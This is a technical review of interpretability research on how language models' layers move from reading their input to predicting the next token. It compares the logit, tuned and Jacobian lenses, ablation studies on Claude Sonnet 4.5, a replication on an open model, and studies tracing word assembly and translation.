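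The distinction matters most when a task gets harder. When Chen and colleagues increased the depth of function calls in a program from one to three, the answer became available at about the same layer, but the share of programs in which it became ready and the model then answered correctly fell from 61.1 to 2.5 per cent.

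## Reading next-token predictions from intermediate layers

A lens scores every token in the vocabulary at every layer to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there, whereas a probe tests for one chosen property. The two most common lenses often show the same prediction appearing at different depths.

### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. It treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one:

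logit lens(h(ℓ)) = unembedding × normalise(h(ℓ)).

A softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The model's real scores come from

unembedding × normalise(h(ℓ) + sum of the updates from all later layers),

so, as Belrose and colleagues point out, the logit lens amounts to setting the later updates to zero.

The lens needs no training, but it works only if intermediate states already use the directions that the unembedding reads. Nostalgebraist gives two reasons to expect this. First, each layer adds to the residual stream, so it is easy to keep using the same directions. Second, training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. Even so, a model could rotate its states in the lower layers and rotate them back at the top without changing its output, and the lens would show noise in between.

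In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the lens sometimes showed nonsense in the very early layers, then words of the right part of speech or style, and then better guesses. After "an aut", for example, the early guess was "oreceptor" and the later one was the correct "oregressive". The current token seemed to disappear after the first layer. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected the layers to change gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output.

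One example did not fit the idea that the input disappears. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top guess only in the last few layers, so the model must have retained information about it. In an addition to the post, nostalgebraist looked beyond the top guess and showed that current tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and that the first "plasma" was especially well preserved.

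### The tuned lens

The logit lens fails on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the current token in more than half of the layers. It is also biased towards some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its predictions at most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B differed from the model's final predictions by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

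There are two likely causes. The later updates may not average to zero, and the layout of hidden states drifts with depth. The tuned lens has a learned correction for each:

tuned lens(h(ℓ)) = logit lens(A h(ℓ) + b).

The vector b replaces the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A translates from the layout at layer ℓ to the final one. Every layer has its own A and b. Training adjusts them, and leaves the model alone, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

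sum over tokens of p · ln(p / q),

where p is the model's final probability for a token and q is the lens's. Because the target is the model's own output, the lens gains nothing by learning to predict the text better than the model does.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "and" and the second as the score for "was". If the states that lead to "and" lie near (0, 3) at layer 6, the logit lens gives "and" a probability of 0.05 (ignoring normalisation). A tuned lens that swaps the two numbers gives it 0.95, because the states already encode the prediction, but in a different format from the one the unembedding uses.

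The lenses can also disagree because A can learn to make predictions that the model itself makes only in later layers. If "and" often follows "bank", for example, A can learn to turn the vector for "bank" into a prediction of "and", even if the model has not yet made this connection. The tuned lens may therefore show predictions too early, while the logit lens tends to show them too late. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model completes a phrase about the "best of times" with "worst". The logit lens showed the relevant components only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed them from layer 3.

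Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on features the model also uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they removed one direction at a time from the hidden states. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model (a rank correlation of 0.89). In Pythia 160M, however, the lens and the model responded less similarly to such changes in earlier layers than in later ones, and the earlier layers are where the timing of prediction is most in doubt.

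A tuned lens trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers. The format of the hidden states therefore seems to change gradually through most of the network, although their statistics often changed sharply at the final layer.

### From the current token to the next

In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) measured the depth at which hidden states stop matching the current token and start matching the next one. Their main model was Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. It uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to score them, so the logit lens can detect both the current token and the next one. On 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, they recorded how often each was among the lens's top five tokens. The shift came around layer 17, or 65 per cent of the way through the model.

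In a sequence containing the words "musical chord into the intensities", the lens's top prediction at "chord" was "chord" up to layer 9, "itself" from layer 11 to layer 17, and "into" from layer 18. At other positions, the middle layers produced fragments of computer code. So for several layers between the current token and the next one, the lens showed neither.

A second measure avoids the top-five cut-off. With e as a token's embedding,

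progress = (h − e(current)) · (e(next) − e(current)) / |e(next) − e(current)|²,

which is 0 at the current token's vector and 1 at the next token's. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B also moved from the current token towards the next, though at different depths.

These results are mainly about the format of the model's states. Both measures compare states with token vectors, so they would miss a prediction that the model stored in other directions before layer 17. Lys and colleagues also note that there is no sharp boundary and that different tokens shift at different depths.

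They suspected that traces of the current token interfere with the prediction, so they trained models of 150 million parameters with a gate that could weaken the residual stream before a layer added its update. The gate learned to act mostly at the last layer, which fits the gradient argument. Scores on four text collections rose by only 0.3 to 0.8 points, so any interference seems small in models of this size.

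Other models appear to shift much earlier. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) fitted one linear map from each layer's states to the input embeddings and another to the final states, and measured how much each map rotated the states. After the first layer of GPT-2 large, the median rotation to the input embeddings rose from 0 to 56 degrees, and the rotation to the final states fell from 71 to 46. By this measure, the states were already closer to the output than to the input after one layer.

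Some of the contrast with Gemma may come from the method, since a fitted map can find a prediction that the token vectors do not reveal. But the models themselves probably differ too, because results also varied between models when the logit lens was used on both. The current token disappeared from its output after one layer in GPT-2 but remained through more than half of BLOOM's layers.

The two tokens may also be present together. Models such as Mistral 7B have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti et al., 2025) decoded the same states with both. The current and next tokens often coexisted through the whole stack, with the next token already present in the first layers. This observation was made while building a visualisation tool, and the paper gives no counts, but it is plausible because the residual stream can hold both tokens at once. The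 "shift" would then be a change in which token is more prominent.

By default, the tool blends the two matrices in proportion to depth, so at layer 8 of 32 the input matrix has three-quarters of the weight. This blending alone could make the decoded tokens shift from input to output across layers, even if the hidden state stayed the same.

### Early guesses and their revision

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to track predictions across the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top prediction for the next token at every layer. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions.

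Later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the early guesses. In Pythia, the figure was almost 80 per cent for first-layer guesses among the ten most frequent tokens, and close to 100 per cent for those outside the top hundred. The name "Guess-then-Refine" is therefore somewhat misleading.

The layer at which the final prediction first became the top guess varied with the type of word. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, this happened around layer 5 of 32, on average, for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the top guess was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction for function words and punctuation as for content words.

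This difference may exaggerate how early the model determines function words. If the lens outputs "the" at almost every position in the first layers, it will be right wherever the final prediction is "the", even if the model has not yet used the context. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they recorded the last time a token entered the top ranks. But a default output that happens to be correct might never leave those ranks, so this check does not fully solve the problem.

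In one experiment, a model was given four solved examples and then answered either a multiple-choice question with a letter from A to D or a question about the sentiment of a film review with "positive" or "negative". According to the tuned lens, the valid answer options reached the top ranks within about the first half of the network, and the later layers determined which one ranked first.

To test this, the researchers copied the hidden state at the answer position from a sentiment question into the same layer during a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter if they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it after the transition. The tuned lens estimate of the transition's depth was about right in three of the four models, but too late in Llama 3 8B.

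The model therefore seems to determine the kind of answer before the specific answer. Choosing the right letter usually requires understanding the question, so this is evidence that the model doesn't finish interpreting its input before it starts predicting. However, earlier layers may have formed an understanding of the question at other positions, which the later layers then use to compare the options.

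### Three geometric phases

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used the tuned lens in a different way. They trained lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and then studied the corrections that the lenses had learned. If A is the identity matrix plus a correction, a singular value decomposition of the correction gives the k directions of the residual stream that the lens changes most. For neighbouring layers they computed

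similarity = (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂ + … + cos θₖ) / k,

where the θs are the principal angles between the two sets of directions. The similarity is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. It rose in the lower layers, levelled off, and fell near the top, and the researchers divided the network accordingly:

| Phase | Share of depth | Tuned lens agrees with final prediction | Logit lens agrees |
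|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding | First 20% | Rises from 20% to 35% of positions | About 1% |
| Hoisting | Next 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Focal convergence | Last 21% | Rises further | 30–50% |

The figure for the first layer is uncertain because the paper gives both about 20 per cent and 28 to 33 per cent. At that layer, the tuned lens ranked the final token in its top five about twice as often as it ranked it first. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the first phase places several candidates in the residual stream, the second raises one above the others, and the third puts it into a form the unembedding can read. Deeper models had longer middle phases, but the first and last phases took up nearly the same number of layers regardless of depth.

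The evidence is best for the last phase. The logit lens improved sharply there, and the layers' updates became up to ten times longer and concentrated on fewer directions. These measures support a late change of format without depending on a trained lens. The first boundary is less convincing because the method looks for one boundary in each half of the network, so it would find three phases in any curve that rises and falls. The tuned lens also improved smoothly across both boundaries. No interventions tested whether the phases have different causal roles.

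### Predictions or word frequencies?

A tuned lens would produce frequent tokens even if the hidden states at a layer carried no information. In that case, the lens could do no better than give the same output everywhere. The constant output with the lowest average KL divergence is the average of the model's final distributions, and its top token would be very common. So the many frequent tokens in the first layers could be the model's predictions or a default that the lens learned in training.

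Gupta and colleagues ran two controls. The first compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average probability at the final layer. The two were close, which shows that the lens does not overestimate the probability of frequent tokens overall. But the lens would also pass this test if the intermediate layer held no information about the final prediction, because it would then output the final-layer average for every input.

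For the second control, the researchers retrained the lens on Pythia 6.9B with the influence of "the" on the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. This is better evidence, since training put little direct pressure on the lens to favour the word, but it is not decisive. The unembedding stays fixed, so a correction that raises the scores of other common words could also raise the score of "the". The researchers also argue that a biased lens would favour frequent words at every layer. However, a lens would default to frequent words only where the states contain little information, which is most likely in the early layers.

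The logit lens cannot settle the matter. In the same early layers, its top guesses were mostly tokens outside the thousand most frequent, probably because it could not decode the states. It is also biased toward certain words. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applied it to image patches in a language model with an added vision component. In pictures with cats but no dogs, it ranked "dog" above "cat" on the patches showing cats until about layer 45. The paper therefore subtracted such false wins from the correct ones. With this control, the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50, while the Jacobian lens, a gradient-based method, distinguished the animals from the first layer.

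There is better evidence that the early guesses contain some real prediction. In Pythia, about 20 per cent of the first-layer guesses of very frequent tokens matched the final prediction. The ten most frequent tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions, or 3.3 per cent each on average. Always guessing the most common token would therefore probably be right much less than 20 per cent of the time, so the early guesses must reflect some information about the text.

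That information could be little more than the identity of the current token. Chang and Bergen searched for small sets of weights that predict the next token from the current token alone (bigram prediction). They kept the embeddings, the unembedding and the normalisation, and set all other weights outside the chosen set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough to match bigram predictions closely in models of up to 1 billion parameters, with the largest share in the first layer's MLP. These predictions came from the model's own unembedding, so a trained lens could not have supplied them.

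The search could have created some of this ability, since it also found fairly good bigram predictors in untrained networks, especially those given trained embeddings and unembeddings. The ablation provides stronger evidence that the model relies on the bigram weights. Removing them from the full model severely damaged its next-token prediction, while removing equally many random weights from the same components had almost no effect. The model may still use these weights for more than bigram prediction. These results are evidence that the network has partly separate components, but the ones that make the simplest predictions are mostly in the early layers.

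*Darkness Visible* (2026) provides a useful baseline by also applying the lenses to the bare embeddings of a 12-layer model, before any layer has run. The table shows how often each lens's top guess was the actual next token:

| State after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Layer 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| Layer 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
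| Layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The lens alone can account for the 3.5 per cent at the embedding. The first layer adds 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that it contributes to prediction, although it may only make the current token easier for the lens to use. At this layer, the top prediction after "Abraham" was already "Lincoln", which requires almost no interpretation of the wider text.

Under the tuned lens, accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points per layer between layers 1 and 5, and by 4.5 points per layer between layers 5 and 10. Accuracy under the logit lens accelerated similarly, so the acceleration is unlikely to come from the tuned lens's training. This pattern fits separate stages better than steady refinement, although predictions still improved a little in the lower layers and some later revisions made them worse. The tuned lens ranked the correct token first in at least one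 layer for 47 per cent of positions, but the model's final prediction was correct for only 39 per cent.

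## The Jacobian lens and three bands of layers in Claude models

The logit lens and the tuned lens both treat an intermediate hidden state as an unfinished prediction of the next token. But a state can also hold content that affects only later tokens, or that leads to an answer without ever appearing in the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built the Jacobian lens for such content and used it to divide the layers of Anthropic's Claude models into three bands. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so their layer numbers are relative depths.

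### How the lens works

The Jacobian lens is based on what a small change to a hidden state would do to the model's outputs. A change to the state at layer ℓ and position t affects the final state at t and, through attention, the final states at later positions. If the change is small, its effect is close to linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

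J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over all prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards.

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and then apply the model's own final steps:

Jacobian lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(unembedding × normalise(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))).

With the identity matrix in place of J(ℓ), this would be the logit lens.

Averaging keeps the effects a direction has in most contexts and cancels those it has in only a few. Suppose a small step in some direction raises the later score of "spider" by 2 in one prompt and by 1 in another. The same step raises the score of "web" by 3 in the first prompt and lowers it by 3 in the second. The average effect is 1.5 for "spider" and zero for "web", so the lens associates the direction only with "spider".

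Much of the difference between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens comes from including later positions. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball" is an unlikely next token after "Jordan" but the right one a few tokens later. If the state at "Jordan" already contains "basketball", a lens that considers only the next token can easily miss it. Nanda also notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. In Monea and colleagues' terms, the full version covers both the prediction job and the state job.

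Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a specific word that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens was the best at finding these words, and the tuned lens was the worst. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, while the Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network. For a question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers, whereas the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network onwards. The Jacobian lens is therefore useful for finding intermediate content, but a poor guide to when the next token first becomes predictable.

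The comparison also helps show whether the tuned lens finds real predictions in early layers or just reflects word frequencies. When the researchers removed the tuned lens's learned constant, b, its output in the first third of Sonnet 4.5 became almost identical to the logit lens's output. The tuned lens's advantage at these layers therefore came from a correction that is the same for every input, which favours the word-frequency explanation for Sonnet 4.5. In Pythia, however, the early guesses did contain some information about the text.

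### Four measurements

Gurnee and colleagues call the three bands "sensory", "workspace" and "motor", by analogy with a theory of the human brain. They place the boundaries at about 38 and 92 per cent depth, mainly on the basis of four measurements:

| | Sensory (0–38%) | Workspace (38–92%) | Motor (92–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the lens at predicting the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
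| Excess kurtosis of the lens's scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top token across nearby positions | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls back towards chance |
| Dimensions that the lens's vectors span | Few | Most of the residual stream | Somewhat more |

Excess kurtosis measures whether a few scores stand far above the rest:

excess kurtosis = average of (score − mean)⁴ / variance² − 3.

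Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and would be about 95 if one token in a hundred scored 1 and all the others scored 0. A value near zero in the early layers means that the lens's output there looks like noise. Persistence is high when the same token stays at the top from one position to the next, as one would expect of a topic but not of a next-token guess. The last measurement uses the vector that the lens associates with each token in the vocabulary at each layer. In the early layers, these vectors are squeezed into a small part of the residual stream, so the lens barely distinguishes between tokens.

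One example shows the upper boundary. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" across a range of layers. In the final layers, the top token was "edly", which the model was about to output.

These four measurements are evidence of order and, to some extent, of format, but they are not fully independent because they all use the same lens. The existence of a motor band also follows partly from how the lens is defined. A state at the last layer cannot affect later positions, so any such lens must show next-token scores near the top. The definition does not fix where the switch happens, however, and the switch at 92 per cent is later than the last boundaries that Lombardo and colleagues (79 per cent) and Queipo-de-Llano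 and colleagues (85 per cent) found in other models with other methods.

The tuned lens could read "red" in the middle band, so the low next-token accuracy there does not show that the model has yet to begin predicting. Between about 38 and 58 per cent depth, the average cosine between the Jacobian lens's vectors and those of the logit lens also rose from near zero to around 0.7. The format therefore moves steadily towards that of the output within the middle band, with no single change at either end.

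### One of two countries

The lower boundary has support from an experiment whose main measurement does not use the lens. Gurnee and colleagues took 16 pairs of country names and 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In place of a country's embedding, they inserted a mixture of two:

mixture = (1 − α) × embedding of B + α × embedding of A.

They raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the hidden state at that position after each layer. They then calculated the share of A with the same kind of projection that Lys and colleagues used between the current token and the next. The share is 0 at the state for pure B and 1 at the state for pure A.

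In the early layers, the share followed α fairly closely, so a mixed input gave a mixed state. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, the state was usually close to one of the two countries and switched abruptly between them at some value of α.

To measure how abrupt the switch was, the researchers calculated how far α had to move for the share to go from 10 to 90 per cent. This distance would be 0.8 if the state changed in proportion to the mixture. The measured distance fell steeply between about 21 and 42 per cent depth, so most of the sharpening happened before the middle band began or just as it did. The researchers also examined individual sentences at the most ambiguous mixtures. Most of the shares were near one half in the early layers, but near 0 or 1 by the middle of the workspace band, so the model settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in the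 rest.

This is fairly good evidence that the model identifies what a token refers to, a basic part of interpretation, well before it forms its final prediction. But ordinary text does not contain half-and-half tokens, and the result may reflect how the model corrects an unfamiliar input more than when it finishes interpreting a familiar one. A pronoun or an ambiguous phrase could take longer to interpret.

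The experiment was partly a response to Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory. In that theory, an input enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden amplification that happens fully or not at all. In the first draft of *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they wrote that ignition in the model "remains to be fully demonstrated". They suggested showing a model an image at different levels of contrast, to see whether the middle layers switch on at a threshold while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast. After the researchers ran further analyses, Dehaene and Naccache added that the later layers do move quickly to an all-or-none representation of one reading. The experiment with mixtures doesn't replace the contrast test, because every mixture contains some country. It shows that one reading beats another, but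 not that a faint input is either fully admitted or shut out.

### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" part of a hidden state as the part that can be written as a positively weighted sum of a few of the lens's vectors, usually no more than 25. In the middle band, about 25 vectors are active at a typical position. Together, these vectors account for at most a tenth of the variance in the hidden states, so most of what these layers represent lies outside the J-space.

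To find out what the J-space does, the researchers removed much of it. At every position, across a span of layers, they found the ten most active vectors and deleted the state's component along each. They spared any token among the ten most likely outputs of the intact model, so that the ablation would not simply block the answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, counting school mathematics with and without written working as two:

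| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even in the heavy version | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Falls well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Multi-step reasoning, trivia questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summarising, writing sonnets |
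| Depends on the form of the answer | School mathematics, which suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps |

The heavy version of the ablation reduced accuracy on multi-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. At most positions in ordinary text, it had much less effect on the next-token prediction. Where the prediction changed, the model usually produced a plausible continuation that didn't reflect something it should have inferred, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

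Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the research, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not need the J-space. The results on the fourteen tasks are more mixed, since the model could still choose the right answer from a list but did much worse on trivia questions, where it had to produce the answer itself.

The ablation did not separate interpretation from prediction. Judging grammar and finding an answer in a passage both require interpretation, and both survived, as did most ordinary next-token prediction. The ablation disrupted work that depends on an inferred idea the text does not state. This shows a difference in causal role between routine and less routine processing, each of which includes both interpretation and prediction.

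The failed tasks are hard to interpret because the ablation spared only likely next tokens, while the lens also picks up words that the model will output later. The ablation may therefore have removed parts of an upcoming summary or sonnet along with the inferences behind it. This explains the failures on multi-step questions less convincingly, since their answers are short. The tasks that the model could still do may also have relied on active vectors that the ablation left in place, since it removed only ten at each position.

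### What the middle band means for two stages

The contents of the J-space are hard to sort into interpretations of the text and early predictions, which are what one might expect the middle layers to hold if there were only two stages. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Spider" is an interpretation, because it is what "the animal that spins webs" refers to, and also a step towards the prediction "8".

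The same overlap appears in a list of animals followed by colours, where representing the list's category is hardly different from predicting its later items. After Sonnet 4.5 had read several animal names, the lens's top tokens were mostly animals, including ones that came later in the list. When the list changed to colours, the animals largely disappeared from the top tokens after a single colour.

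Much of the model's parsing takes place outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 read a sentence in the past tense, a probe for tense responded by about six standard deviations even after the researchers had removed the probe's J-space component, and the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. In another test, they gave the model Spanish passages and swapped the J-space vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still tell when a sentence in another language interrupted the text.

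The same layers therefore contain two kinds of representation. One holds a few nameable ideas that many computations can use, and the other holds grammar, language and similar details in forms that serve particular purposes. The two kinds differ in format and causal role within a layer, so dividing the model by depth alone would miss the distinction. This does not mean the model is divided into separate parts. In the same collection of reviews, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that the research does not show self-contained modules outside the J-space, and that the model may consist of many circuits integrated to very different degrees.

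Depth still matters inside the middle band. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked the model either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence does not describe. The test used 63 such items, and the researchers removed the vector for the implied concept at one of two depths:

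| Depth of removal | Asked to name the concept | Asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54% | Almost no effect | Wrongly names it about five times as often |
| 75–92% | Names it less often | Names it even less often than before |

At the greater depth, the vector for "France" prepares the model to output "France", while at the lesser depth the model uses the same concept to rule "France" out. This is the clearest evidence in the study that causal role differs between depths, and it puts the change inside the workspace band, some way below the motor band. If there is a predictive stage, it may well start before 92 per cent depth, with the motor band as only its last part.

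The model's weights show a similar gradient. Gurnee and colleagues found that the input weights of MLP neurons matched the J-space most strongly early in the middle band, and the output weights did so late in the band. Many neurons therefore seem to read from the J-space soon after it forms, while more of them write to it closer to the output. The shift is gradual, and neurons that read from the J-space and neurons that write to it both occur throughout the band.

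Claude Sonnet 4.5 has had substantial training beyond next-token prediction, which could have created this arrangement. However, the researchers also found a working J-space in a base model, which had only been pretrained. Next-token training therefore seems to be enough to produce a J-space, although the researchers do not know when it appears during pretraining or how it depends on model size.

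### Are the early layers really empty?

Gurnee and colleagues leave open two explanations for the low scores in the first third of the network. The early layers may not yet contain ideas that the model could put into words, or they may contain such ideas but the lens fails to read them. The lens could fail because an early state passes through many more layers than a later one before it reaches the output, and its effects may differ so much between contexts that they cancel in the average.

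Two observations that do not depend on the lens suggest that something does change at about this depth. One is the experiment with mixed countries. The other, from the model's weights, is that the directions in which MLP neurons write match the next layer's attention weights more closely near the start of the middle band than elsewhere. Neither shows that the early layers contain no interpretation. Sonnet 4.5 could hardly judge grammar without it, and the lens tends to miss low-level parsing at any depth.

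*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* shows that the lens can work at early layers on image patches. But those patches had already passed through a separate vision network, which had probably done the early work of recognition. With text, the language model has to do that work itself.

### A replication on an open model

Working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They built the lens from only 25 prompts, which should be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that even ten worked nearly as well as 1,000. The results were mixed:

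| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the lens's vectors across layers | Similar blocks, but less clean, with four or five overlapping bands |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping intermediate words in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Recalling a fact in two steps | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate idea |
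| Rhyming poetry and multi-step arithmetic | Not replicated |

Gurnee and colleagues warn that the transitions between bands are more gradual in some models and sometimes contain smaller blocks, and that sampling only 25 layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are. If Qwen's middle band consists of two or three overlapping bands, then "three stages" is a convenient summary of Sonnet 4.5 but doesn't describe next-token models in general.

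On two-step facts, swapping an intermediate idea such as "France" in Sonnet 4.5 took effect about 17 percentage points of depth earlier than swapping the final answer, which suggests that the model finds the country first and its capital afterwards. In Qwen, however, the vectors for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and attributes the failures on poetry and arithmetic to possible mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. He accepts that models keep intermediate results in a shared space, but is not convinced of all the finer claims about its structure, which include the bands.

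Nanda and the two collaborators also found that when Qwen read a line whose genre was unclear, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" or "this sentence". The original study had not reported this. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, these tokens appeared first, followed shortly by "song" or "poem". When earlier text made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens were much less common and the genre appeared sooner.

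They then pushed the hidden states away from these tokens to see whether the model still understood the text. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unmodified model recognised the pun, but the modified model's response praised the egg's nutritional value. Across several kinds of wordplay and verse, the intervention made the model less likely to recognise the context. This suggests that an idea such as "the meaning is unclear" can help trigger further interpretation well above the first layers. The evidence is preliminary because there were only two hand-picked prompts of each kind, and deleting the tokens' directions instead of pushing against them had little effect.

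## Tracing single mechanisms: word assembly, translation, fact recall and planning

Lenses and probes describe what a layer's states contain, usually averaged over many tokens. Researchers have also traced single computations from input to output to find which layer does what at which token position. They have done this in some detail for joining word pieces, translating a word, recalling a fact and planning a rhyme. Most of these studies change something inside the model and observe the output, so they give evidence about the causal role of the parts they change as well as the order of the steps.

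### Joining word pieces

The Llama 2 7B tokenizer splits "northeastern" into four tokens, "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. To use the word, the model has to combine the tokens, which it can do only at the last one unless the context makes the word predictable earlier.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read the current token and its neighbours from the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a long word or a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", both the current token and the ones before it quickly became hard to read in the early layers. Other tokens did not show this "token erasure".

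The pieces are probably not lost, however. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took the state at a word's last piece and inserted it into a prompt for the model to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2 7B, the model wrote out all the pieces correctly in 64 per cent of cases. The state seems to have switched from encoding the pieces to encoding the whole word. When lenses and probes show a fall in information about the current token, this can therefore be a sign of interpretation and need not mean that prediction has begun.

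Kaplan and colleagues also split ordinary words artificially, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the state at "ts" was closest to the model's input vector for "cats". The match rate peaked at over 80 per cent at layer 15 of 32 and then fell, possibly because the state was starting to represent the predicted next token instead. This kind of interpretation would then end near the middle of the network. But the repetition test, on words that the tokenizer itself splits, peaked by layer 7, so the depth depends on the words and the method.

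Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the joining more exactly by copying activations between runs. Llama 2 7B joins "po" and "or" well, meaning that its state near the top resembles its state when it reads "poor" as a single token, but it joins "err" and "or" badly. Both pairs end in "or", so any difference there must come from the first piece through attention. Copying only the second layer's attention output at "or" from the good run into the bad one moved the result, on average, 53 per cent of the way towards the good word. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", the same copy moved the result 1 per cent of the way, while copying the MLP output moved it 53 per cent. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one.

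The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, but at different depths. Models that encode the relative distance between tokens by rotating queries and keys needed 1 to 5 layers, and models with a learned vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10. All twelve were trained to predict the next token, so the objective alone does not determine how many layers this part of interpretation takes.

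Kaplan and colleagues believe the MLP looks the word up in a kind of inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter concluded that it does not, because the result changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP's output up and down. This is weak evidence, since adding half of a looked-up vector would presumably also have an intermediate effect.

The next-token prediction depends on the joined word. Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the prompt "The capital of [country] is" with the country's name split in two, and it answered correctly 88 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 74 per cent when they cancelled a few random MLP updates, and to 41 per cent when they instead cancelled the same number of updates that matched the country's name.

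When a model writes a long word, it has to do the reverse and split the word into pieces. Feucht and colleagues describe earlier work that found neurons in the upper layers that help with this. For example, one might respond to "st" by promoting "rag", on the way to "straggler". So the model predicts the next piece of a word in the upper layers at one position, then joins the pieces in the lower layers at a later position.

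### Translating a word

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word such as "fleur" (flower). They applied the logit lens at the last position, where the model has to output the Chinese word. Llama 2 70B went through three phases:

| Layers (of 80) | Relative depth | Uncertainty about the next token | Language of the leading guess | Token energy |
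|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0–50% | About 14 of 15 possible bits | None | About 20% |
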